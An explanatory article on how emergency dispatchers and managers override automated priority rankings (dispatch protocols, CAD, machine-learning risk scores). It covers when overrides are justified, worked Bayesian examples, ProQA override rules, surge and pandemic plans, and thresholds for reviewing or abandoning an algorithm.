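# Manual override of automated emergency-response priorities during a crisis: procedures and risks

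## What sets the priorities in an emergency, and what does it mean to override them?

In emergency response, a manual override is a person's decision to serve calls, patients or districts in a different order from the one software produced. Emergency services need an order because at busy times they have more calls than ambulances. Armies and hospitals were sorting the wounded by urgency, a practice known as triage, long before computers existed. Software now does much of this sorting, often before a person has assessed the case.

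A *prioritisation algorithm* is any fixed rule set or trained model that ranks calls, patients, places or requests by which should come first. The definition deliberately covers both machine-learning models that estimate how sick a caller is and the scripted questions that American ambulance dispatchers first read from printed cards in the late 1970s, which nobody would now call AI, because both put some people ahead of others and can be overruled by staff.

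### One call, from answer to arrival

Suppose that a woman in an American city rings for help because her husband, who is 61, has a pain in his chest.

A caller with an emergency may dial the ordinary ten-digit number that dispatch centres keep for noise complaints and towed cars instead of 911. In some places an AI agent now answers that line, deals with routine questions and hands over to a person whatever it recognises as an emergency. WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) described short-staffed centres that have turned to AI for these calls, and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that Westcomm Regional Dispatch would phase in a multilingual system. Such an agent need not give the call a priority code, but it still decides which calls need a person now, and a caller with chest pain depends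 on that decision.

If she does dial 911, a call-taker confirms the address and opens the *dispatch protocol*, a scripted set of questions, such as whether he is awake, is breathing normally and has had heart trouble before. The answers determine a priority code, and the same answers give the same code no matter who asks the questions. The widely used Medical Priority Dispatch System has a numbered script for each kind of complaint (chest pain is number 10) and grades urgency by letter, with Alpha near the bottom and Echo, for cases such as cardiac arrest, at the top. A chest-pain patient who is not fully alert gets a Delta, one step below Echo. Each ambulance service decides for itself what to send for each code, including which codes get lights and sirens and which can wait.

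Patients with the same code can still differ a good deal, and at busy times several of them may be waiting at once, so some services add a machine-learning risk score. Developers use past calls to fit a model that predicts what happened to the patient (what the crew found, whether the hospital admitted them, whether they died) from what the call-taker knew at the time. The dispatcher can then use the model's score for each new call to order patients who share a code. Other models analyse the sound or words of a call in progress and flag a likely cardiac arrest. Researchers in Sweden and Denmark have tried such tools on live calls. Even the people who built a model can find it hard to work out why it gave a call a high score, whereas anyone can read a protocol's rules.

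The code, with or without a score, then goes into *computer-aided dispatch* (CAD), the software that records incidents, tracks vehicles and proposes or assigns units. CAD sorts the waiting incidents, usually by code and then by time waited. For the incident at the top, it looks up what kind of crew the code calls for, locates the free vehicles with that crew by satellite, estimates their travel times and ranks them from quickest to slowest. A dispatcher, often a different person from the call-taker, accepts the proposal or picks another unit. That choice also affects other callers. For example, if the nearest ambulance is the only one covering the north of the city, sending it means the next caller there will wait longer.

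The dispatcher can still reassign an ambulance after it has left. If a child stops breathing two streets from its route, the dispatcher may divert it, and the man with chest pain goes back into the queue. His dispatch code stands until paramedics examine him and replace it with their own judgement.

### Above the dispatch room

In a flood or a wildfire, emergency managers set another group of priorities at a higher level. These officials coordinate the police, fire service, hospitals, utilities and charities of a county or state, usually from an emergency operations centre, and they mostly have to rank places and requests. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the software on offer, cataloguing 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies between October 2025 and March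 2026.

To plan evacuations, some products divide a county into zones in advance and publish the map. Fire-spread models then simulate how the fire will grow, and traffic models estimate how long each zone needs to empty. If the fire could reach two zones in three hours, a zone that needs four hours to clear has to go before one with a single wide road out. In the alert and evacuation products that Jensen and colleagues examined, AI mostly supplies forecasts, draft messages and routes, while sending the alert, signing the order and moving the residents are still left to people or fixed rules.

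Damage reports work differently because the software has to create the list before anyone can rank it. A model compares satellite images from before and after the storm and assigns each building a damage class. Drones cover less ground but in finer detail. A manager can then send search teams or inspectors first to the blocks with the most buildings in the worst class. If clouds or trees hide a building, the model may class it as undamaged, which moves its street down the list.

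An emergency also brings requests for supplies and staff. A hospital may want a generator, a shelter may want water, and two towns may want the same road crew. Jensen and colleagues counted 118 products for requesting, allocating and delivering these resources. They found that the AI was strongest at showing where resources are and working out where to send them, and that most of the products were commercial fleet and supply-chain tools adapted for emergencies. A route that a delivery company considers good may not be one that a county considers fair, so somebody has to decide what the software should minimise.

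An emergency manager who moves one zone on the evacuation list may also affect far more people than a dispatcher who moves one call, since the zone may contain thousands of households and the call involves one caller and perhaps a few others.

### Recommending, acting unless stopped, and simply acting

How a person overrides an algorithm depends on what the algorithm does with its own output.

Many of the tools above only make recommendations. CAD proposes a unit and waits, and a risk score appears on the screen. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes AI in call centres as a decision-support tool that assists staff. A dispatcher can override a recommendation simply by doing something else.

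Other systems act unless someone stops them. Some ambulance services set CAD to alert the nearest crew automatically as soon as a call reaches the highest code, and the dispatcher can then cancel or reassign the crew. This saves seconds in a cardiac arrest, but it also limits the time for an override. Once the crew is on the road, changing the assignment delays help for another patient.

A third group acts without giving staff a chance to disagree, as when an AI agent answers a question about a towed car and ends the call. In *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the 911 director of Monterey County, California, reported that the county's AI system took 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker. The director presented this as a gain in efficiency,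 and for an overstretched centre it may well be one. But someone would need to go back and listen to the calls to find out how many were resolved correctly.

Emergency calls partly belong to this third group too. April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), the American professional body for 911 staff, told the Independent Tribune (*Emergency assistance*) that some centres are experimenting with AI triage of 911 calls during major public events, such as a crash on a busy interstate, when dozens of drivers may ring about the same wreck. In Orleans Parish, Louisiana, according to NTIA, AI triages crash-related 911 calls when every call-taker is busy. This is sensible enough because most of those callers are reporting something the centre already knows. The danger is to a caller who is ringing from the same stretch of road about something else.

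A system's level of automation can change with workload, whatever its formal label. A priority code is formally a recommendation, but it also fixes the call's place in the queue, so it takes effect by default if nobody looks at the bottom of the queue. A dispatcher reads every entry on a quiet night, but when sixty calls are waiting, the same software with the same settings has in practice moved from recommending to acting unless someone stops it.

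### Undertriage and overtriage

*Undertriage* means giving a case too low a priority for its real urgency, and *overtriage* means giving it too high a one. Both are judgements made in hindsight. Nobody knows the real urgency during the call, so researchers reconstruct it afterwards from what the crew found or what the hospital did.

No service can eliminate both overtriage and undertriage. Suppose a service receives 1,000 chest-pain calls, 50 of them from people in real danger. If it sends its fastest response to all 1,000, it undertriages nobody and overtriages 950. If it tightens the rule so that only 200 calls qualify, including 40 of the 50, it overtriages 160 people and undertriages 10. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, and only better information about the patients can reduce both.

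The error rates in this example depend heavily on the denominator. The ten missed cases are 20% of the 50 urgent patients but 1.25% of the 800 calls given a low priority. The 160 overtriaged callers are about 17% of those who were not in danger and 80% of those who got the fast response. Published figures use more than one of these denominators, so two services with identical performance can report very different error rates.

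Undertriage harms the caller, who waits too long, while overtriage harms later callers, because an ambulance sent to a pulled muscle is unavailable when the next call comes in. Dispatch protocols generally lean towards overtriage because a wasted journey is less serious than a death in the queue, and this does little harm while there are vehicles to spare. When the vehicles run out, the 160 unnecessary fast responses start to delay help for some of the other 840 people, who include all 50 of those in real danger.

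### Three sizes of override

An *override* is a person's decision to act on a priority other than the one the algorithm gave. A call-taker overrides the algorithm when the answers are right, the code follows from them, and she acts on a different code. Correcting an input, such as a mistyped age, is not an override, because the algorithm still sets the priority.

The smallest kind is the *single-case override*, which changes the priority of one call, patient or request. The answers in the husband's case produce a mid-level code, but the call-taker can hear in the background that his speech has begun to slur. She moves him up a grade, using an override function that dispatch protocol software commonly has. If no ambulance is free, someone else, the *displaced case*, now waits longer, and the people in the room may not know who that is.

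A *rule change* alters how the algorithm ranks a whole class of cases for a period. On the third day of a heatwave, for example, a medical director might order that every call about fainting in a person over 75 go up one grade until the following morning. No one has assessed these callers individually, and most have not called yet. One order can correct an error that dispatchers would otherwise have to catch dozens of times a night, but a mistaken order repeats its error in every call it covers until someone remembers to lift it.

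*Fallback to manual working* means switching off or ignoring the algorithm and ranking calls by hand. For example, if an earthquake cuts the data link and CAD shows every ambulance where it was an hour ago, the shift supervisor might tell staff to write each call on a card and sort the cards on a table. Staff then have to set every priority themselves, including the thousands of easy ones that the software would have got right.

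The emergency manager has the same three choices. She can move one evacuation zone up the list because she knows it contains a nursing home the model does not account for. She can set the logistics software to put hospital requests first until power returns. Or she can discard the damage map, because the satellite passed over before the second storm, and rank the districts from radio reports.

### How common these tools are in late 2026

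Counting the tools that set priorities takes some care, because much of what vendors sell to call centres as AI, such as transcription and translation, does not rank callers. The EU AI Act, as quoted in RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), lists as high-risk the systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set dispatch priority. A tool that only transcribes does neither, but it can still affect priority indirectly if it gets a word wrong and another model scores the transcript.

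The most recent figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. This category is broad, since a centre that has only seen a sales demonstration could reasonably say it is evaluating AI. The figure also describes centres, although the survey sampled individuals, several of whom might work at the same centre. Respondents said AI should start with call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff. None of these tasks involves ranking emergency calls, although an agent answering non-emergency calls has to recognise any emergencies among them.

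An earlier survey, the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1, gives separate figures for each tool. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports them as about one in four for transcription, 19% for translation and 10% for pilots of automated triage or virtual assistants. The survey had 1,379 respondents, and NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes it as a joint project of NENA and Carbyne, a company that sells call-handling software. A vendor has some interest in high figures, which makes the low one for triage more believable. The survey is more than a year old, though, and a good deal can change in this field in a year.

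Neither survey measures prioritisation algorithms in the wide sense. Large dispatch centres have used scripted protocols and CAD for decades, and few people who work with them would report them as AI in a survey. The share of centres where software ranks calls in some way is therefore probably well above 42%, and the share where a trained model ranks emergency calls is probably well below it. The two kinds are also merging. APCO International, another professional association for dispatch staff, noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* in June 2026 that it had partnered with the software firm GovWorx to bring its call protocols into GovWorx's CommsCoach ASSIST product.

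Surveys can also miss practices that a service does not disclose. Seattle's fire department began using AI to analyse medical 911 calls in 2023. It did so for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) later reported that a 2019 memo had warned of bias by accent, disability and race, that the department had not addressed the warning before it started, and that experts wanted the system suspended until a public evaluation was complete.

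In the RAND review of available products, Jensen and colleagues found 96 for taking in, triaging and dispatching requests for help. They described the main innovation among these as an assistant that transcribes, translates and summarises so that call-takers can handle more calls. Products that score priority are counted in the same group, so fewer than 96 rank callers. The researchers did not observe which products are in use or how well they perform.

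In a 2025 study by Argonne National Laboratory, 23% of local emergency management offices and 58% of state offices had access to AI of any kind, and only 11% at either level had it in-house. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Access might mean only a chatbot that drafts press releases, so even fewer offices probably have an AI-generated ranking of zones, damage or requests that they could override.

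## When is there good reason to override?

A dispatcher who disagrees with a ranking may be right, but disagreement alone is not a good reason to override it. She has good reason when she can identify something specific that went wrong in producing the ranking. The algorithm may have lacked a fact or used a false one, its developers may have trained it on emergencies unlike this one, or they may have given it an aim that does not suit the incident.

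### Facts the algorithm never received

Suppose two people have slipped on ice and hurt a hip, and a risk score rates them equally. One is lying in her hallway and the other in a car park at minus ten, a difference the model has no field for. A dispatcher who sends the ambulance to the car park first is using a fact that the score could not reflect. The registry entry for a Swedish trial of such scores, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch* (on Decentrialz), lists the risk of hypothermia outdoors among the factors that affect who gets the ambulance, along with the patients' locations and whether health staff are already with them. None of this shows how accurately dispatchers act on such facts.

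*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, September 2026) describes in detail what dispatchers in Wales know that is missing from their software. The study covers a desk where two people, a critical-care clinician and an allocator, watch every emergency call in the country. They pick out the few patients who need intensive care at the scene from a specialist team, sent by helicopter or road. Nearly 2,000 calls come in each day, and about 15 get a team.

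The desk had no AI tool, and the researchers wanted to learn where one might help. A researcher spent more than 50 hours among the staff at work, including five shift handovers, and about 50 more in meetings and discussions. The researchers then carried out 22 hours of structured observation over three day shifts and two night shifts, using pen and paper to record who was talking to whom and why. An exchange took place every two minutes on average. Most often, the two colleagues were updating each other on the overall picture, such as which teams were free and which calls were competing for them.

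Staff held some of this information only in memory, including where the field teams were and when each was likely to be free. They kept other facts in memory or on paper, such as how much room each hospital had that day and which team had started its shift with an equipment problem. They also knew the actual skills and equipment of the ambulance crews near an incident, which often differed from the official record.

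This was one small desk with unusually expert staff, and even there human knowledge did not always help. The call system once let ordinary call-takers flag calls they thought the desk should see, but they flagged many that did not need a specialist team and missed many that did. The function was eventually dropped.

### Inputs that are wrong or out of date

Staff should correct a wrong input if they can do so in time, then let the algorithm rank the call again, because the rest of its calculation may be sound. An override is appropriate when the correction would take too long or the form has no field for the correct information.

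Wilson and colleagues give the example of someone who falls and ends up underneath a heavy object or an animal. If the caller mentions the fall first, the call-taker may open the protocol for falls, which asks how far the person fell but not about the weight on their chest. The priority code will then be too low even if the caller answers every question accurately. Starting again under another protocol would correct the code, but a dispatcher who has heard about the crush injury should override it rather than wait for that.

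Other inputs are correct at first but out of date an hour later. A patient who was alert when his wife called may have become drowsy while waiting, and the queue will not show this unless someone calls back.

Some inputs are merely doubtful. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* cites earlier research that linked wrong dispatch decisions to second-hand information, poor descriptions and too few questions. If the caller is a neighbour repeating what he heard through a wall, the patient may be more or less sick than the code suggests. The dispatcher should ask another question and raise the priority only if the answer supports it.

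### A crisis unlike the past

After an ice storm cuts the power, some people run generators indoors or bring in a barbecue for heat, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. The first symptoms are headache, dizziness and nausea. In an ordinary January these symptoms seldom mean danger, so a model trained on data from such months will give them low priority. This mismatch between a model's training data and the cases it now handles is called *dataset shift*.

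A well-documented case comes from hospitals during COVID-19. Many American hospitals use a model made by the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed what a fever meant. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not check how many alerts were correct. Part of the rise may have been justified, because hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards.

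Dispatchers have grounds to change the order of a priority list only if the crisis affects some callers more than others. If it multiplies everyone's odds of serious illness by the same amount, the scores are wrong but the order is still right. Carbon monoxide, for example, makes a headache more worrying but a broken wrist no worse.

### The wrong goal for the incident

An algorithm can rank calls badly even when its data are correct. Suppose a river is rising towards the only bridge to a village, where a woman has a serious infection but is stable for now. A list sorted by present urgency puts her below a dozen callers in town, but in two hours no ambulance will be able to reach her. A manager who wants to save as many people as possible over the whole night has good reason to send one now.

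A milder conflict occurs in everyday dispatching, where algorithms that minimise long-run response times make some callers wait so that later ones can get help sooner. Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems*, presented this approach to first responders, who objected that a call hardly ever reveals how serious an incident is. A dispatcher typically has five to ten seconds to choose a vehicle, and the responders thought it too risky to hold back the nearest one from an emergency of unknown severity. The researchers accepted the objection and used their algorithm to reposition idle vehicles between calls instead.

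The system's goal is a matter of policy, and when a dispatcher replaces it with her own, call by call, the policy depends on who is on shift. If there is time, whoever has authority over the goal should change it for everyone.

### Poor reasons

A caller's ringing back four times is usually weak evidence that the case is urgent. Insistence is evidence of urgency only if people calling about the seriously ill insist more often than other callers do, and many frightened people insist about minor injuries. A mayor who wants his own district searched first may know that a school roof has collapsed there. That is an excellent reason to go there, whether the report comes from the mayor or the school caretaker.

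General unease is harder to dismiss, because an experienced person's hunch may rest on something she has noticed but cannot yet name. The hospital nurses in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* believed in their intuition but preferred not to call for help on that alone, even though, unlike dispatchers, they could see the patient. Unease alone would not justify an override, but it can prompt a dispatcher to ask a question whose answer might. For example, the Welsh staff mentioned calls about a choking child on which they could hear a baby crying. An unsure clinician would immediately ask whether that baby was the patient, since a baby who can cry can breathe.

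A third mistake, easy to make without noticing, is to count the same evidence twice. A dispatcher might move a patient up the list because she is 84, although the model already used her age to calculate the score. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this error under the name *correlation neglect*, which means treating a recommendation as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence.

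### Two callers and one ambulance

Two patients, A and B, are waiting for one ambulance. The model puts the risk of serious illness at 10% for A and 6% for B, and delay would harm both equally if they are seriously ill, so the ambulance should go to A first. How strong would new information about B have to be to justify sending it to B instead?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

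- Odds for A: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111
- Odds for B: 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.064

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the new fact turns up among seriously ill patients divided by how often it turns up among the rest. To match A, B needs a ratio of 0.111 ÷ 0.064, or about 1.74 using the unrounded odds, and B still ranks below A if the ratio is any lower.

Suppose the call-taker notices that B has to stop for breath between words, which no question in the protocol covers. If, among patients like B, 30% of those who are seriously ill do this and 10% of the others do, the ratio is 3. B's odds rise to 0.191, a risk of 16%, so she should go first. If the figures are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5 and her risk rises only to 8.7%. The pauses are then still evidence that B is seriously ill, but too weak to move her ahead of A.

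"Patients like B" means patients who gave the model the same information as B. This is why B's age adds nothing. If she is 84, so is everyone she is being compared with, whether seriously ill or not, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A dispatcher who doubles B's odds for her age anyway arrives at 11.3% and sends the ambulance to the wrong house. (If she suspects that the model gives age too little weight in general, that is a complaint about the model, and one patient is poor evidence for it.)

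Many facts are only partly new to the model. If B has already told the call-taker that she is short of breath, the model has counted that, and the pauses add only what her answer left out. The 30% and 10% would then have to be calculated from patients who also reported being short of breath, and the ratio between them would probably be smaller.

If delay would harm one patient more than the other, the ambulance should go to the patient for whom risk multiplied by harm is greater.

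| Harm that delay would do to B, compared with A | Risk at which B draws level | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 20% | 3.9 |
| The same | 10% | 1.74 |
| One and a half times as much | 6.7% | 1.12 |
| Twice as much | 5% | None: B already goes first |

On the original scores, B goes first if delay would do her more than about 1.67 times (10 ÷ 6) as much harm as it would do A. The same reasoning applies if a nurse is with A. She may not change his 10% risk, but if she halves the harm that waiting would do to him, the ambulance should go to B, although A still has to wait longer. Estimates of harm are usually rougher than estimates of risk, so a dispatcher who wants a particular order can easily find a harm figure that produces it.

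A dispatcher can't do this arithmetic in ten seconds, but she can ask herself whether the model already had the fact, and whether she would be surprised to find it in a patient who gave the same answers and turned out to be fine. People seem to need this reminder. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

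### What staff need to see

A dispatcher can avoid counting a fact twice only if she can find out what went into the score. The Welsh staff, who were reluctant to let software suggest which patients should get a team, told Wilson and colleagues that human oversight would be meaningful only if the person responsible had been able to review what the caller or someone at the scene had said. They wanted the software to show at least its reasoning and whether its source was the patient, a paramedic, a bystander or someone in another known role. For an immediate dispatch, compelling evidence from the call record might be enough instead.

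The Welsh staff wanted the person and the algorithm to have much of the same information. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, shared information makes people do worse with AI advice because they count it twice. The two positions are compatible because the people in the model ignore the overlap, whereas a clinician who can see which facts the software used has a chance to leave them out of her own judgement. However, the Welsh staff were talking about a tool they had only imagined, and they also worried that checking its evidence would take up time and screen space when they had least to spare.

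### From single cases to a rule change

Suppose that on the first night after the ice storm, dispatchers move up twelve headache calls and crews find carbon monoxide in five of the homes. That is a strong case for changing the rule. Staff can define the affected calls in advance (headache, dizziness or nausea at an address without power), and the reason for moving them up will hold until the power returns. A rule would also cover the thirteenth caller, who may reach a dispatcher who has not heard about the other twelve. Staff could not write this rule if the dispatchers had recorded only "sounded worse than the code" for each override.

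The wording of staff comments can be a better guide to faulty alert rules than the number of comments. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues examined 120 rules at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group where staff could type a reason for dismissing an alert. They found 62 rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement. When they ranked the rules by how often staff commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the roughly 12 expected by chance. When they ranked them by the share of comments containing irritated language, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. One rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the rule was repaired, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

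A sudden change in the number of overrides is worth investigating. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes eight alerts at the Mayo Clinic that staff overrode about 95% of the time, month after month, mostly because the alerts were poorly designed or required by regulation. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, jumped in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic, but hospital practice had changed, and the team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff.

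*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff in two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. The reason they chose most often was "physician approved override", which gives a reviewer no information about the patient. These were hospital alerts rather than priority lists, but a dispatch centre could review its overrides in the same way if staff gave usable reasons.

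### When to stop using the algorithm

A new rule works only if its inputs are correct. Suppose that a fault attaches some callers' answers to other callers' records, and staff cannot tell which records are affected. They could override the errors they notice, but they could not trust the order of the remaining calls. That justifies switching entirely to manual sorting if staff can do better by hand. With 200 calls waiting and only two people to sort them, an automated list with one in ten entries out of place may still be the better choice.

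Often only part of the system has failed. If CAD no longer has accurate vehicle locations, its recommendations about which ambulance to send are unreliable, but the priority codes are unaffected because they are based on callers' answers. Staff can keep using the codes and find the nearest crew by radio.

### Setting the threshold beforehand

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses had complained that there were too many. That delay is longer than most floods last. Wong and colleagues concluded that hospitals using such alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly. Agreeing on a threshold in advance is one way to speed this up.

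The choice of threshold takes some care. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for alerts whose frequency at least doubled or halved. In the weekly figures for the 24 hospitals, the number of sepsis alerts never doubled, rising from the usual 950 or so a day to about 1,500. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%, but only in the fourth week, about when Michigan acted anyway. A threshold of one and a half times the usual share would have caught the change a week earlier.

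Setting the threshold for a rule review too low wastes staff attention. If dispatchers normally override for a given reason once an hour, chance alone will produce three or more such overrides in an hour about twice a day, and five or more about once every eleven days. A centre that wants to review its rules after five such overrides in an hour therefore has to measure its ordinary rate before the incident. It might also require that the five come from at least two dispatchers, in case one is mistaken.

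Staff on duty are also badly placed to choose a threshold during a crisis. They are busy, they may have grown used to working around the fault, and an official may be calling to ask that his district go first. Fallback needs a similar threshold, such as the share of vehicles whose last reported position is more than five minutes old. Override and fallback both need a condition for returning to normal operation.

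## Who may override, and what steps should they follow?

A threshold agreed in advance helps only if someone on duty has the authority to act on it. The best-documented rules for overriding the priority of a single call are those for ProQA, the software many centres use to run the Medical Priority Dispatch System. A manager or a doctor usually has the authority to make changes that affect hundreds of calls, and the rules for those changes are scattered across surge plans, pandemic protocols and hospital policies.

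### Raising one call in ProQA

When the call-taker has entered enough answers, ProQA opens a Send screen with the resulting code in green. Any higher codes open to her appear in yellow, and she overrides by selecting one. Braunschweiger, in *Green vs. Yellow*, gives the example of a patient with a mild headache, which the protocol codes as Alpha. The patient adds that he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when this happens. ProQA does not capture that fact, and Braunschweiger thinks it calls for a Charlie response. (The grades run from Omega at the bottom through Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta to Echo.)

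Braunschweiger, who has taught ProQA classes for the company that sells it, sets several conditions for overrides. Both the agency's policy and its medical control, the doctors responsible for its clinical standards, must allow overrides and define their limits. The call-taker should know the local crews and what they can do, and should record her reason for overriding. The quality improvement unit should then review the call and involve the medical director if necessary. Reviewers can find these calls easily because an overridden code ends in zero. For example, a chest-pain call raised to Charlie becomes 10-C-0.

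The override function is meant only for when the call-taker believes the crew the code would send could not adequately assess or treat the patient. During a flood, the more pressing question is often when a crew will go rather than which one. A call-taker who raises a code to get the same ambulance sooner is using the function for a somewhat different purpose, and a centre that wants to allow this should put it in its policy.

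### Why only upwards, and why often not at all

A call-taker can also lower a code in ProQA by correcting an earlier answer. The medical director of New Orleans's ambulance service asked what a call-taker should do if she has sent several units to a cardiac arrest and then learns that the patient has obviously been dead for some time. Clawson, in *A Suddenly Discovered OBVIOUS Or EXPECTED Death*, replied that she should answer the first question again, which changes the code from 9-E-1 to 9-B-1. This corrects an input and is not an override. A call-taker can therefore lower a code only by giving an answer that the protocol recognises, although she can raise one because of a fact that the protocol does not cover.

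This asymmetry probably exists for the same reason that protocols lean towards overtriage, but that reason is weaker when ambulances are short. If ten Alpha calls are waiting and call-takers raise six of them, those six still compete with one another, and the other four move behind them in the queue.

When Braunschweiger asks dispatchers in his classes whether their agencies let them override, the answer is "invariably 'no.'" This is one trainer's experience, not a survey. The agencies usually explain that they bought ProQA partly to remove subjective judgement from the decision. Braunschweiger responds with a remark by Brian Dale, then an official of the academy that maintains the protocols, that ProQA recommends nothing and only presents the most likely code for the answers given. He still thinks overrides should be rare, and cites a 2007 study of dispatchers' overrides in London led by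 Jeff Clawson, who created the protocol.

Dale's distinction matters little where local rules require the centre to follow the code. ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), which covers part of southern California, requires centres to dispatch according to the response level it sets for each code. Elsewhere in California, Kern County Public Health's *EMD Policy* (2023) preserves the fire chief's authority to send equipment beyond the approved medical response, so at least some of the discretion there belongs to someone outside the dispatch room.

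Banning overrides keeps priorities consistent, but a call-taker who is sure that the code is too low may be tempted to choose answers that produce the code she wants. If she does, the record will contain a false symptom instead of an openly recorded override.

Reviewers also need a fair standard. *Applying Reasonableness*, in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch, suggests that before marking a departure from protocol as a fault, they ask whether it was clearly an error, whether it improved the management of the call or scene, and whether it helped the protocol run more smoothly. They should also consider the conditions the dispatcher worked in, since she could not pause and rewind the call as they can. In Monterey County, California, reviewers document each departure they question, the dispatcher's response and the action taken, and report all of it to the county's EMS Agency.

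### Changing the rule for everyone

A manager can usually change the priority of many calls without changing the protocol's questions for call-takers. Version 13.0 of the dispatch system had 1,828 possible codes, and as Braunschweiger explains, an agency can assign a separate response to each. A manager can therefore order that, until morning, callers with a certain Alpha code get a nurse's phone call instead of an ambulance. Ending the order only requires going back to the old list of responses.

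In the largest emergencies, the power to override passes to a command structure. When a British ambulance service declares a major incident, meaning one that needs special arrangements, a strategic commander sets the aims, a tactical commander makes the plan and an operational commander carries it out. SECAmb's *Incident Response Plan* (2024), which covers south-east England, allows only staff with the service's authority to take these roles and requires everyone else involved to respect the chain of command. A dispatcher, who may well be the first to realise how serious the incident is, still needs that authority to act as a commander.

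Surge plans deal with the more common problem of too many calls and too few ambulances. SECAmb's *Surge Management Plan* (2025) has separate measures for answering calls, dispatching ambulances and providing clinical advice, because a change in one affects the others. For example, if the service answers calls faster without adding ambulances, more people wait for an ambulance. An earlier version, SECAmb's *Surge Management Plan* (2023), told staff to consider the risk of deterioration in every patient, especially those whom telephone triage had placed outside Categories 1 and 2, the two most urgent in England. Patients in the less urgent categories have the most time to deteriorate unnoticed because they wait longest.

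East of England Ambulance Service's *Clinical Safety Plan Update* describes three levels of pressure above normal working and limits the measures at each to the minimum needed to prevent harm. SCAS's *Demand Management Plan* (2022), from the ambulance service for south-central England, is unusually clear about how to end such measures. Once demand falls below the trigger, the duty manager must lower the level as soon as possible and tell the commander who authorised it, along with partner organisations. This division of labour is sensible because the duty manager can see the queue, while the commander may be busy with something else. However, if demand hovers around the trigger, the service could switch back and forth repeatedly. Setting a lower threshold for ending the measures than for starting them would prevent this. For example, they could start at 60 waiting calls and end at 40.

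Low thresholds can also trigger measures by chance. Kern County Public Health's pandemic plan lists a sustained 5% rise in 911 calls over an operational period among its decision points. In a centre that usually takes 200 calls in such a period, chance alone would produce a rise of 5% or more about a quarter of the time. A centre should therefore define "sustained", because that requirement has to screen out chance rises.

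### Pandemic protocols

The dispatch system also has a preset rule change for epidemics, called Protocol 36, which lets a service send less than usual, or nothing, to patients who probably have the epidemic disease. Barrus (2020), in *Pandemics, Epidemics, and Outbreaks*, says that centres may use it only during an officially declared outbreak and that the local medical director decides which codes get a reduced response. At Level 0, staff count cases and send the usual crews. At Level 1, the service considers referring Alpha patients elsewhere. At Level 2, it considers reduced responses for Charlie patients. At Level 3, it considers reduced responses for Delta patients and may refer some Charlie patients elsewhere. The service can lower the level or stop using the protocol when infections become manageable.

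Agencies make most of these decisions before a call comes in. *Outbreak Testing* (Sandoz and Scott, 2014) states that each agency must approve a response in advance for every code at every level of severity. The call-taker enters the current level and ProQA adds a letter to the code, so 36-C-1B and 36-C-1C describe the same kind of patient at different stages of the shortage. A reviewer can see from the code alone which rule was in force.

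Even a carefully prepared rule can fit the previous epidemic but not the current one. Under the version that Sandoz and Scott described, call-takers were not to use Protocol 36 for anyone aged 65 or over, because swine flu seldom made that age group seriously ill. In 2020, however, Barrus expected local doctors to list people aged 65 and over as high-risk. Anyone who activates a stored rule should first check that its assumptions fit the present emergency.

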